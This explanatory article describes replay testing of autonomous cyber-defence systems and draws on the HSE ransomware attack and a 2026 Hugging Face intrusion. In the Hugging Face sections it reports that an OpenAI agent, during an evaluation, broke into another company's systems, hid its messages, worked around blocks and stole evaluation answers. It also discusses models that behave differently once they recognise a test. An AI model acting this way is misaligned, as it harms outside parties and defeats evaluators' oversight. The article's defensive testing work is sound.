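# Shadow-mode evaluation of autonomous cyber defenders: testing response systems on past incidents without letting them act

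## How a replay test works and what it can measure

Shadow-mode evaluation tests software on real inputs without letting it act on them. In computer security, the software is an autonomous defender, a program that chooses response actions during an attack without waiting for a person. A tester gives the defender the evidence from an incident and records each action it proposes and when, but carries none of them out. The tester then compares the proposals with what human responders did. When the evidence comes from a past incident and reaches the defender in its original order, the test is called a historical replay.

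In most organisations, a human team called the security operations centre (SOC) reviews security alerts and responds to them. Much of the team's evidence comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on computers that records activity, raises alerts and can isolate a machine or block a program. An autonomous defender chooses the response instead of the human team. In a 2023 joint report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute defined autonomous cyber defence as protection, detection and response "without direct human tasking". They found no such system in operational use at the time. Commercial products now take some of these actions automatically, within narrower limits.

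The argument for autonomy is speed, and CSET points out that a defender loses that advantage if it must wait for human approval at every step. In one attack that Microsoft describes, intruders tried to encrypt machines over the network about half an hour after their activity began. They failed on the protected machines because Microsoft's software had already contained the account they were using. Microsoft is describing its own product, but half an hour is a short time for a team of people to notice, agree and act.

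### Containment actions and the cost of an error

Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading. Isolating a device cuts its network access, so the attacker can no longer control it remotely or use it to reach other machines. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers one device and ends after a set time, or earlier if an operator releases the device. Disabling an account, which Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* describes as suspending a compromised account, stops an intruder who has stolen a password and may be using it from several machines. Blocking traffic closes a single route, such as the one to an outside server that controls the malicious software.

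Each of these actions does harm when the target had no part in the attack, an error called wrongful containment. Isolating the wrong laptop leaves one employee without a connection. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's commentary on trackr.live, describes the realistic bad case as a user who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes. Disabling the wrong account locks a person out everywhere at once, or stops the program that uses the account. Wrongly blocking a server's traffic can halt a service for all its customers. The iTnews article *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Microsoft's automatic isolation was still a preview in May 2026 and applied only to end-user workstations. Operators can undo these containment actions by releasing the device or enabling the account again, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic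 attack disruption action* explains, but they cannot undo the permanent wiping of a computer, which CSET lists among the risky actions.

Attackers can also provoke the error. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, a SANS Institute paper reports that a researcher simulated convincing signs of attack, which caused an automatic defence to disable every account in an organisation's directory, including administrators' accounts.

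An organisation that first tries a new defender on its working network takes all these risks before it knows how often the defender errs. Serious attacks are also rare, so the trial could run for months without a useful case. *Shift-AI* (2026), an engineering article from Mercedes-Benz.io, recommends starting with read-only access because the agent can then be wrong without causing damage. Replay can also reveal when a new version performs worse than the previous one. The software company Datadog added a feature to its incident-investigation agent that improved one type of investigation while others got worse. No test failed, and the engineers had no way to replay real production conditions to detect the decline.

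### Where the term comes from

The practice predates its name. IBM's user manual for the 1130, a small 1960s computer, advised customers changing systems to enter the same transactions into both the old and new systems for a while and compare the results. It said the variety of transactions mattered more than the volume, which is still good advice for choosing incidents to replay. It also warned of time spent "deciding which system, if either, was right".

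Web companies automated the comparison. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes a procedure in which engineers send a copy of live traffic to the new version of a service and collect its responses without returning them to users. Diffy, a tool from Twitter, is based on the premise that two versions are equivalent if they respond similarly to a large and diverse set of requests. That premise suits replacing old software with new, but it does not suit testing a defender, because a defender is not meant to reproduce a human team's delays, and a difference from the humans may be either an improvement or a mistake.

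Tesla made the phrase "shadow mode" familiar. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the company planned to run its driving software in the background of customers' cars and gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents. A later letter to the California authorities, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018, described features that run "without actuating vehicle controls" and allow a comparison with how people drive. The letter's claim is more modest than the 2016 one. A recording can show that the software would have braked earlier than the driver, but it can't show the counterfactual outcome, which is whether the crash would still have happened if the software had acted.

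Medicine uses the same arrangement in what it calls a silent trial, where a model makes predictions about current patients but clinicians cannot see the predictions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, give "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms, and *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS study, uses "shadow mode". *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, found 75 that met its criteria, and reported that terminology varied widely and that there were no formal guidelines.

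### Replay, live shadow runs, simulation and test ranges

A historical replay uses stored evidence, so a tester can repeat it for every new version of the defender. A live shadow run uses current alerts while human analysts decide and act. *Shadow deployment*, from the documentation of the open-source rules engine ezrules, recommends testing a change on stored history first, to check that it is reasonable, and then on current traffic, which may differ in data quality, season or type of transaction. Results can differ greatly between the two. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants whose AUC, a score where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the developers moved it to current patients. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between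 0.85 and 0.91.

Neither kind of shadow test lets the defender change anything, but simulations and test ranges do. A simulation replaces the network with a simplified model that computes the effect of each action. CSET compared several simulators with standard lists of attack and defence actions and found that the simulators covered only a small fraction of those actions. A test range carries out the actions on machines set aside for testing. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), for instance, every episode starts from the same stored state of the network. *PocketAgents* (2026) argues that an offline test of a model's answers would miss the effect of enforcing them.

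### The replay, step by step

**Collecting the evidence.** The tester gathers the incident's alerts, login records and network logs, along with the human actions and times recorded in tickets, logs or a post-incident review. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises that such reviews cover what happened, what actions the team took and how effective they were, so a well-run organisation will have much of this on file. The tester should also collect records of harmless activity from the same hours. Investigators tend to preserve data from the machines they found to be compromised, and a test limited to those machines cannot measure whether the defender would contain the wrong one.

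A replay must stamp each item with the time it became visible to responders. A log entry carries the time of the event, but responders may have received it an hour later because a server uploads its records in batches or someone had to retrieve a disk. The replay must also show each item as it was at that later time, so an alert that an analyst subsequently marked "confirmed attack" must go back to its original state. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running predictive models inside hospital record systems, notes the equivalent fault in medicine, where developers select past patients by criteria that nobody could have observed at the moment of prediction.

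The replay runs on a simulated clock, and the defender receives each item when the clock reaches that item's visibility time. The clock must keep running while the defender computes, because a proposal that takes two minutes to produce would arrive two minutes late in a real attack. The defender's software must also read the simulated time, or the alerts will appear to be years old.

A defender searches logs and looks up addresses in threat databases as well as receiving alerts, so a replay test must answer those queries with data from the time of the incident. Today's database may list an address as malicious that nobody had reported then, so the tester must use an old copy or leave the lookup out. Some searches will find nothing because no one collected the data, even though the same search would have returned a result during the incident. Stored logs can't supply that missing data, which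 is one reason to restage an incident on fresh machines, as *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) does.

A replay test replaces every action tool with a stub. Action tools are the functions that the defender calls to isolate a device or disable an account. A stub has the same name and accepts the same inputs as the tool it replaces, but it only records the call and its time.

A replay test has to map the defender's actions and the human responders' actions to common classes before comparing them. A responder may have written "pulled the machine off the network" in a ticket, while the defender called a function with a device number. Both actions belong to the class "isolate device", and they match if the device is the same. OpenC2, a standard vocabulary of security commands that CSET reproduces, is a starting point, with entries such as deny, contain, stop, restore and delete. But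 it is too coarse to use unaltered. Its "contain" covers both isolating a single file and isolating an entire machine, which have very different consequences. Classes that broad would inflate the measured agreement between the defender and humans.

To score the test, the tester counts the matches, the wrongful containments and the documented actions that the defender never proposed. The tester also computes how much earlier or later each matching proposal came than the documented action.

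### What the stub should answer

A real tool reports back, so the stub must too, and what it returns affects everything the defender does afterwards. *Grey and dark releases and A/B testing*, a guide to software releases, describes returning a mock success message as the common approach for web services. That works when the test ends with the request, but an incident continues after the stub replies. If the stub reports that a laptop has been isolated and the log then shows the laptop copying files from a server, the defender could reasonably conclude that the attacker has defeated the isolation. It may then propose harsher measures in response to a problem that the test created.

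A replay test can instead return an error when the defender tries to act. *Sandboxed replay*, part of the documentation for the open-source testing tool Shadow, describes returning a failure and an explanatory message for a blocked operation. The error is consistent with the later log, but a message such as "not executed" also reveals that a test is under way, and a defender built on a language model may then behave differently. The evidence for this is thin. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) relays an incident report in which models responded differently after signals that their targets were real, and repeats the report's caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

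A third option is for the stub to answer "request recorded, awaiting approval". This imitates an escalation in *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, which separates proposing an action from authorising it and uses a safety gate that can block a call, turn it into a dry run or escalate it. The answer is true and fits a log in which the laptop stays online. It also doesn't reveal the test if the defender gets the same answer in normal service. A defender designed to act alone will not get that answer in normal service, and may spend the rest of the replay waiting or repeating the request. The pending answer still seems the least damaging of the three, provided that the tester counts repeated requests as one proposal.

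### Lead time and the divergence point

A small invented incident shows how the measures work.

| Occurred | Visible to the SOC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 09:03 | EDR reports that an e-mail attachment has started a script on laptop A |
| 09:34 | 10:15 | An employee's account logs in to the file server from laptop A; the server uploads its login records once an hour |
| 09:50 | 09:52 | EDR reports a password-stealing tool on laptop A |
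| 10:22 | 10:23 | A network monitor reports that laptop A is copying many files from the server |
| 10:40 | 10:40 | An analyst isolates laptop A |
| 11:10 | 11:10 | An analyst disables the employee's account after EDR reports its use on laptop B |

Suppose the defender proposes at 09:53 to isolate laptop A. Lead time is the time of the documented containment minus the time of the proposed one, so here it is 10:40 minus 09:53, or 47 minutes. A negative value would mean the defender was slower than the analysts. If the defender never proposes the action, there is no lead time, and an average over the remaining cases will make the defender look better than it is unless the tester also reports the misses.

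The login record shows why visibility times matter. Suppose the defender proposes to disable the account one minute after it receives that record. If the replay correctly releases the record at 10:15, the proposal comes at 10:16, 54 minutes ahead of the analysts. If the replay instead releases it at 09:34, when the login occurred, the lead grows to 95 minutes. The extra 41 minutes come entirely from giving the defender evidence before any responder could have seen it.

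Even a correctly computed lead time can mislead. CSET observes that human defenders can rarely act without further approval, so part of the 47 minutes may have been spent waiting for a manager's approval, and the organisation might require the software to wait too. A defender that isolates every machine at its first alert will also have excellent lead times, so the figure means little without the number of wrongful containments.

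The divergence point in this replay is 09:53, when the defender's proposal first differs from what the analysts did. Until then, the log describes the situation the defender would have faced in service. After that, it describes a network in which laptop A stayed connected for another 47 minutes. The copying at 10:22 is in the log because nobody had isolated the laptop, so any later proposal based on it relies on evidence that the defender's own action would probably have prevented. A slower defender that had proposed nothing by 10:40 would diverge then instead, and the rest of its evidence would come from a network the analysts had already made safer.

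### Agreement, correctness and outcome

Readers of replay results can easily confuse three questions: whether the defender agreed with the humans, whether it was right, and whether its actions would have led to a better outcome.

Measuring agreement requires only the documented response. In the example, the defender and the analyst both isolated laptop A, so they agree on the class and target of the action and differ in its timing. But the analysts may have isolated the wrong machine or missed one, and a defender that repeats their mistake scores as well on agreement as one that repeats a correct response.

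To judge whether the defender was right, the tester needs a separate finding of which machines and accounts the attacker controlled, usually from the forensic investigation after the incident. Judging by that finding alone can make a bad rule look good. A defender that isolated laptop A at 09:03 because of the script alone would also have picked a compromised machine, but the same rule would cut off every employee whose attachment starts a harmless script. Testers can detect this problem only by replaying ordinary days and false alarms as well.

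Organisations most want to know whether the outcome would have been better, but they cannot determine this from the log of one incident. The medical literature treats this question separately from the other two. *DEPLOYR* holds that the ultimate evaluation of a model is an estimate of its causal effect on outcomes, and *AI as an intervention* lists silent trials and the retrospective estimation of untaken actions as separate forms of evaluation. In the example, isolation at 09:53 would very likely have stopped the copying from laptop A. But the attacker had been using the employee's account since 09:34 and might have given up, or turned to laptop B an hour sooner, while the analysts were still unaware of the login.

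## Two public incidents set up as replays: Ireland's health service in 2021 and Hugging Face in 2026

The laptop example had a clock time for every event and a complete list of what the analysts did. Public records of real attacks rarely have both, but two are detailed enough to replay: the ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) in May 2021 and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The defender's proposals for both are illustrations. No system was run, and the times assume that it would have acted as soon as the evidence appeared.

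### The HSE attack, from first infection to shutdown

The HSE, which runs Ireland's public health services, had more than 70,000 devices and a five-person security operations team in 2021. The main public record of the attack is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised machines remotely, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands but did not block them. The HSE's servers had the same setting. Nobody monitored the antivirus alerts around the clock, and PwC records no response to this alert.

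Investigators found no significant activity between 1 April and 6 May. On 7 May the attacker began using highly privileged accounts and moved to the HSE's servers, where the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six machines. HSE staff did not notice those alerts until a supplier pointed them out on 12 May. By then the attacker had also entered seven hospitals' systems through the shared national health network.

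Some of the hospitals saw signs of the attack before the HSE did. On 10 May a hospital that PwC calls Hospital C asked its security supplier whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. On 12 May Hospital A hired incident responders, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. It also asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. HSE staff traced the addresses to two of their own servers the next day, but concluded that Hospital A was attacking the HSE.

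On 12 May, the HSE's supplier wrote to the security operations team to report alerts on two servers and ask for a full scan, which the HSE ran that day. On 13 May, the supplier wrote again to report that the antivirus software had detected threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May but had not handled them. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Also on 13 May, the Department of Health received a warning from its own supplier and brought in responders, who installed EDR on most of its machines.

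The attacker started the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals at about 01:00 on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting unavailable systems at 02:50. HSE staff found encrypted servers in the data centre at 04:36 and declared a critical incident five minutes later. On a call at 05:10 they decided to cut all the national network's internal and external connections, and by 10:00 the HSE was switching off all its systems.

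The shutdown ended the attacker's access but also cut staff off from e-mail, patient records and laboratory systems. PwC judged it the most pragmatic choice, because the network had too few internal divisions for a narrower shutdown. Investigators eventually found signs of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations.

### Six decision points

A tester could divide this history into the following decision points. Each lead time ends at 05:10 on 14 May, when the HSE decided to disconnect the network. Most are ranges because PwC gives only a date for the evidence.

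| Evidence visible | Documented response | Illustrative proposal | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March: Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on one workstation | None recorded | Isolate the workstation | 43 to 44 days |
| 7 May: Cobalt Strike on six servers | None until 12 May | Isolate the six servers | 6 to 7 days |
| 12 May: supplier reports alerts on two servers | Full scans the same day | Isolate both servers | 29 to 53 hours |
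| 12 May, 23:53: Hospital A has reported a compromise and two HSE addresses | Investigation on 13 May blames the hospital | Isolate the two servers at those addresses | 29 h 17 min |
| 13 May: supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | Request to restart servers | Isolate the 16 systems | 5 to 29 hours |
| 14 May, 02:50: hospitals report unavailable systems | Decision at 05:10 to disconnect | Disconnect the national network | 2 h 20 min |

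The 31 March detection has the longest lead time, 43 days, but the weakest evidence that defenders could have seen it. The ransomware encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts. The HSE could not recover the server, so it could not establish which detections had reached the central console before the attack. If the 31 March alert never left the workstation, no defender reading the central alerts could have acted on it.

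The defender in the table also has EDR, a tool that the HSE's staff did not have. PwC found that the HSE had no security software that could investigate and deal with alerts, so an analyst who understood the 7 May alerts could not have isolated six servers by pressing a button. Part of the defender's lead would therefore come from installing EDR, whether software or a person then made the decisions. The Department of Health's experience supports this reading, because its newly installed EDR blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of its systems.

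Matching is also difficult because the HSE contained nothing before the encryption began and then disconnected everything. Under a strict rule that requires the same action class and target, only the last row matches. Under a looser rule that counts the shutdown as containment of every connected device, all six rows have a lead time. A tester who uses the looser rule should say so, because it compares isolating one workstation with disconnecting a national health service.

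The count of wrongful containments is uncertain too, because even a long forensic investigation leaves doubtful cases. Investigators found malware dating back to November 2020 on other HSE workstations, but no evidence that those infections contributed to the ransomware attack. A defender that isolated one of these workstations would have contained a machine outside the attack, but few security teams would call that a mistake, so these cases belong in a separate category. PwC also contradicts itself on Hospital B, listing it among the hospitals with encrypted files but elsewhere describing an outside review that confirmed the ransomware had not affected it.

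### How the reference time changes the answer

Lead time depends on which human action the tester chooses as the reference. The table below compares a single proposal, isolating two servers at 23:53 on 12 May, with six events from the record.

| Reference event | Time | The proposal came |
|---|---|---|
| First antivirus detection | 31 March | about 42 days later |
| Hospital C calls its supplier about Cobalt Strike | 10 May, 17:06 | 54 h 47 min later |
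| Ransomware starts | 14 May, about 01:00 | about 25 hours earlier |
| HSE staff find encrypted servers | 14 May, 04:36 | 28 h 43 min earlier |
| HSE decides to disconnect the network | 14 May, 05:10 | 29 h 17 min earlier |
| HSE reports that the shutdown is under way | 14 May, 10:00 | 34 h 7 min earlier |

The defender's proposal comes six weeks after the first alert but more than a day before the shutdown, so whether the defender looks negligent or fast depends on which event its timing is measured against.

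The time when humans first became aware of the attack is the hardest of these reference points to define. Staff at Hospital C knew about Cobalt Strike alerts on 10 May but accepted their supplier's reassurance. HSE staff read warnings on 12 and 13 May but did not recognise an attack. If awareness means that someone had read an alert, humans were aware before the defender made its proposal. If it means that someone at the HSE understood what was happening, they became aware at 04:36 on 14 May.

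It is also unclear what counts as first containment. Hospital A was resetting passwords on 12 May, so a tester who counts the earliest containment anywhere on the network would find little or no lead.

The most defensible way to measure the defender's lead is against containment by the same organisation, with that endpoint fixed before the replay begins. For the HSE, this gives a lead of 29 hours and 17 minutes. The tester should also report the delay between the first visible evidence and the proposal, and the margin between the proposal and the start of the damage. The last four hours of the HSE lead fell after encryption had started, when isolating two servers could have prevented much less, so the 25-hour margin is more useful for judging whether the defender might have helped.

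### When one side never contains the attack

Lead time can't be calculated for incidents in which the defender proposes no containment or the humans never carry any out. Counting these incidents as zero in the average would treat them as if the defender had proposed containment at the moment the humans carried it out.

A better method uses the length of the record. Let *D* be the time of the defender's proposal, *H* the time of the documented containment and *E* the end of the record. Lead time is *H* − *D*. If the defender has proposed nothing by *E*, the lead time is below *H* − *E*. If the humans never contained the attack, it is above *E* − *D*. Statisticians call such values censored, but the tester still knows which side was earlier and the minimum difference between them.

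Suppose a tester replays five attacks with records of 72 hours each. In three of them, the defender contains the attack 3, 8 and 10 hours before the humans did. In the other two, the humans contained the attack after 20 and 30 hours and the defender never does, so its lead times are below −52 and below −42 hours. The average of the three complete cases is 7 hours. The median of all five is 3 hours, and finding it doesn't require exact values for the two misses. If the defender had missed three of the five, the median would be a miss, which fairly summarizes a defender that failed in most cases.

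Attacks that neither side contained don't fit in this order, so the tester has to count them separately. Harmless events also need their own count, because the right response to them is to do nothing.

The HSE's human responders contained the attack four hours after the encryption began. A tester can set a deadline at the start of the damage and check only whether each side had contained the attack by then. By that measure the HSE failed, and Hospital A, which does not appear among the encrypted organisations, succeeded. The tester loses detail about timing but doesn't credit the HSE for a containment that came too late for thousands of machines.

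PwC concluded that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department of Health did. Because all three organisations faced the same attacker in the same week, comparing them gives a stronger basis for estimating the outcome of a different response than most logs do. But the attacker had compromised far more of the HSE, and the other two organisations both brought in outside responders.

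### Hugging Face: the pace, the detection and the containment

The attack on Hugging Face moved much faster. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine in the company's data-processing system. Over a weekend, the intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal server clusters. The company recognised that an autonomous AI agent system was behind the attack but did not know which model it used. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations.

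Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. At 19:53 UTC that day, the agent gained full control of a server. By 21:23 it had connected the server to the company's internal network. At 22:43, less than three hours after taking over the server, it used a stolen credential that gave it administrator rights over several clusters.

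Hugging Face says it detected the attack through a system in which language models sort security alerts and look for connections between them. But in the later timeline reported by noze, several monitoring systems raised alerts whose severity stayed too low, and nobody put them together during the attack. These accounts can both be true if the alerts were connected late, but the July disclosure gives no clock time for that step. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before.

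To contain the attack, the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, revoked credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) places the agent's last commands at 13:37 UTC on 13 July and the final record at 14:14, after the security team had cut off access. A defender that proposed isolating the first server at 19:53 on 11 July would have done so 42 hours and 21 minutes before that final record. This is an upper limit on its lead over the security team, which had cut off access somewhat before the final record and had probably blocked some routes even earlier.

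### Whose log is it?

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by running language-model agents over more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. The resulting record is unusually complete, but it is poor evidence for a replay because much of it comes from the attacker's side. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it rebuilt the actions from the agent's own logs, which were on a remote machine the agent had used. Hugging Face's defenders could not see those logs during the attack.

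A replay should therefore release only what Hugging Face's own monitoring produced at the time and keep the reconstruction for scoring. The two differ greatly even for data that Hugging Face's defenders already held, because the agent had compressed and scrambled its messages. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the key. A tester who supplies the decoded messages gives the system under test evidence that took expert work to obtain.

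The reconstruction also revealed a failure that a replay could detect in advance. Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial language models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A defender built on a hosted model could fail the same way during an attack. In a replay, a refusal would look like a decision to do nothing, so the tester should record refusals separately from proposals to wait.

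### What a human baseline is worth at this speed

A lead of 42 hours is very weak evidence of how good the defender is, because almost any automatic response would have a similar lead over humans who take two days. If a slower defender had taken three hours to propose isolating that first server, its lead would still be 39 hours and 21 minutes, only 7 per cent less. But in those three hours the agent acquired administrator rights over several clusters, so isolating one server would no longer have contained it.

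The attacker's progress is a better measure of time in such a case. The tester can report how far the attacker had got when the defender made its proposal, or how many actions the attacker had taken since the first visible evidence. On 11 July, a ten-minute delay gave the attacker time for about 53 more actions on average. Raw counts can mislead, because many actions were failed attempts or searches, and one use of the right credential mattered more than thousands of those.

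The human timing also combines the time before anyone received a serious alert, the time they needed to understand it and the time they took to act. A defender that reads every alert immediately removes the first delay even if its decisions are no better than the staff's. If the organisation's tickets show when a responder was first notified, the tester can compare the decisions more fairly by measuring from that moment.

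A tester can still use the Hugging Face team's actions to judge the defender's choice of action and target, while giving their timing much less weight. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. Revoking stolen credentials and rebuilding compromised servers are sensible responses to those techniques at any speed. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's conclusion that such agents let an attacker replace failed paths faster and increase the "volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

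### When the attacker moves its infrastructure

The agent did not give orders from a fixed server. It used more than a hundred single-use addresses at a public service that records web requests, along with text-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. This makes proposals to block traffic very hard to score. The agent would have abandoned each single-use address anyway, so the absence of later traffic to an address in the log is not evidence that blocking it would have worked. Nor does traffic moving to a new address mean that a block would have been useless, because losing the old address sooner could have disrupted the attack.

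Blocking the entire public service would have been more effective, but it would also have cut off legitimate users. If Hugging Face had blocked its own public datasets, it would have interrupted part of its business. A replay can measure this disruption only if the tester also has records of normal traffic to the same services.

The log contains some evidence of how this attacker reacted to obstacles. When direct outbound traffic failed, it relayed messages through a public application on Hugging Face's platform. On the last day it tried to get around blocks by changing how machines looked up internet addresses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent as rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed a path. These reactions give a tester good reason to doubt that one more block would have ended the attack, but they were responses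 to particular blocks at particular times, so they can't show what the agent would have tried next.

The effect of revoking a credential is easier to analyse, though still uncertain. A tester can use the log to trace which later actions depended on the credential that the agent used at 22:43. Without it, those recorded actions would have failed. However, the agent had also stolen a key that let it create valid identity tokens, and it might have used those to reach some of the same systems. Testing whether the attack would have stopped requires an attacker that can respond.

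### Reviews written with the ending known

People write post-incident reviews to explain a disaster, and they choose evidence for that purpose. PwC described the HSE attacker's behaviour as noisy and concluded, probably rightly, that modern monitoring would almost certainly have identified the attacker's tools. But PwC's timeline includes only the alerts that turned out to matter, not the routine ones that the team of five received in the same weeks. In a replay built from the timeline alone, a defender that isolated a machine after every antivirus alert would get a perfect score.

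The wording of a replay can also reveal how the incident turned out. A phrase such as "the attacker compromised the server" states a conclusion that investigators reached months later, whereas the original evidence was an alert with a file name and a severity level. PwC's term for the first infected machine, "Patient Zero Workstation", shows the defender that the infection spread. A tester has to replace such descriptions with the original alerts or the plainest possible reconstruction of them.

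The replay should include the mistakes people made. On 13 May, for example, an HSE e-mail wrongly identified Hospital A as the source of the attack. A defender working at the HSE that day would probably have received this claim and had to decide whether to believe it. Removing the e-mail would make the defender's task easier than the one the staff faced.

The Hugging Face record changed in a similar way over eleven days. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data and did not know whose model was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the 27 July account, so the account's writers knew who the attacker was and could use OpenAI's information. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, attributes the changes to new evidence and considers the first notice's uncertainty correct at the time.

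Early documents are therefore better for a replay than the final review, even though they are less accurate. The e-mails that PwC cites by date and time show what HSE staff believed on 12 and 13 May. A second person, who knows the records only up to a given hour, can check whether any item reveals what happened later.

### What a language model may already know

A defender built on a language model may have been trained on accounts of the incident. This is likely for the HSE attack, because PwC's review has been public since December 2021 and HHS, the US health department, based a briefing for American hospitals on it. A model might isolate the right servers on 7 May because it had memorized the outcome, and its lead time would then measure memory instead of how well it would handle a new attack.

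No public account of either incident measures how much of it a model has memorized, so a tester has to check the particular model. One way is to show the model the first few alerts with names removed and ask it to identify the incident or predict what comes next. If it answers with the HSE or 14 May, it has failed the check. Passing is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the incident, because it may have learned the sequence of events without being able to name it.

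The 2026 incident is direct evidence that a system may look for the answers during the test, a problem related to leakage from training but separate from it. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agent broke in to steal the solutions to its evaluation. According to noze, the company confirmed access to five datasets of such solutions. A replay should therefore not offer an open internet search, since a defender investigating an HSE server name could find the published review with an ordinary query.

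A tester can choose an incident that first became public after the model's training data ended, even if the attack itself happened earlier. The first public account of the Hugging Face incident appeared on 16 July 2026, so a model trained only on earlier text cannot have read it. This protection is temporary, because later models may be trained on those reports. A developer may also add newer documents after the stated cutoff. Few recent incidents have a public timeline with times to the minute, so a test set limited to recent incidents would be small.

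An organisation's own unpublished incidents are less likely to be in a model's training data, and they match the network the defender would work on. However, outsiders can't check the results, and the evidence may contain passwords and personal data. Hugging Face noted that analysing its logs on its own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A tester who uses a hosted model sends this kind of data outside the organisation, and should find out whether the provider may use it for training.

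Changing the names in a published incident is easy but doesn't reliably disguise it. PwC called one hospital "Hospital A" and described its warning to the HSE on 12 May. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) lists the same warning under the same date and names Beaumont Hospital, so the date and the event are enough to identify Hospital A. A model could similarly recognise the incident from its eight-week duration or the order in which the hospitals were compromised.

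A tester can also alter dates, numbers and the order of events, but these changes can damage the evidence. Moving the Hugging Face attack from a weekend to a Wednesday would remove one likely reason for the slow response. A tester who changes a network address has to change it in every log that contains it, or the defender will see a contradiction that was not in the original evidence. Running the defender on both the original and the altered versions gives some indication of whether it is recalling the incident. If the lead time shrinks sharply in the altered version, the defender may have relied on memory in the original, or the changes may have damaged the evidence.

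### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises the HSE attack can also tell that it is in a test, because the real attack ended years ago. Even without recalling the incident, it may infer this from old dates or from the thousands of Windows 7 computers in the HSE's records. This could change how cautiously the model acts, which is part of what the replay is meant to measure. It may propose a national shutdown more readily than it would in service, because no hospital will lose its systems, or it may become more careful than usual because it is being assessed.

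Telling the model whether its situation is real does not ensure that it will judge correctly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes an evaluation that Anthropic reported, in which the prompt called the environment an offline simulation although it had live internet access. A model can mistake a real environment for a simulation or a simulation for a real environment, and models that have learned to distrust such statements may ignore them.

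A tester can measure the effect by running the same replay twice, once with a plain statement that nobody will carry out the actions and once without it. If the proposals differ, the model's belief about the test affects its behaviour, and its wrongful-containment rate in the replay may not hold in service. If the proposals are the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test both times. Using current alerts from a working network removes most of the signs that reveal a test, but then the tester doesn't know how the incident ends either.

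## Microsoft's guided response: predicting the containment actions that analysts took

The HSE and Hugging Face records each contain only a handful of containment decisions, too few for a reliable error rate. Microsoft can compare software with analysts on a much larger scale because its security products record how customers respond to alerts. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) describes Copilot Guided Response (CGR), a system that learns from these records and recommends responses to new alerts. The paper draws on more than 600,000 alerts for which an analyst's containment action was recorded.

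CGR has been part of Microsoft Defender XDR, the company's combined security product, since April 2024, but it only makes recommendations. Freitas and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system would need very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake, and that this requirement often makes full automation impractical. CGR's offline test still resembles a shadow-mode test, with the analysts' recorded actions as the documented response.

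### From an alert to a recommended action

CGR chooses between three classes of action: containing an account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, often in a cloud service). Microsoft collected 180 days of alerts to train the model. Each alert becomes one row of a table, which lists the organisation, the detector that raised the alert, the product, the category, the severity and 67 numerical measurements. A detector is a rule or model that looks for one kind of suspicious activity, and some regions have more than 100,000 of them. Giving each organisation and detector its own column produces tens of thousands of columns, which a standard statistical method reduces to about 40.

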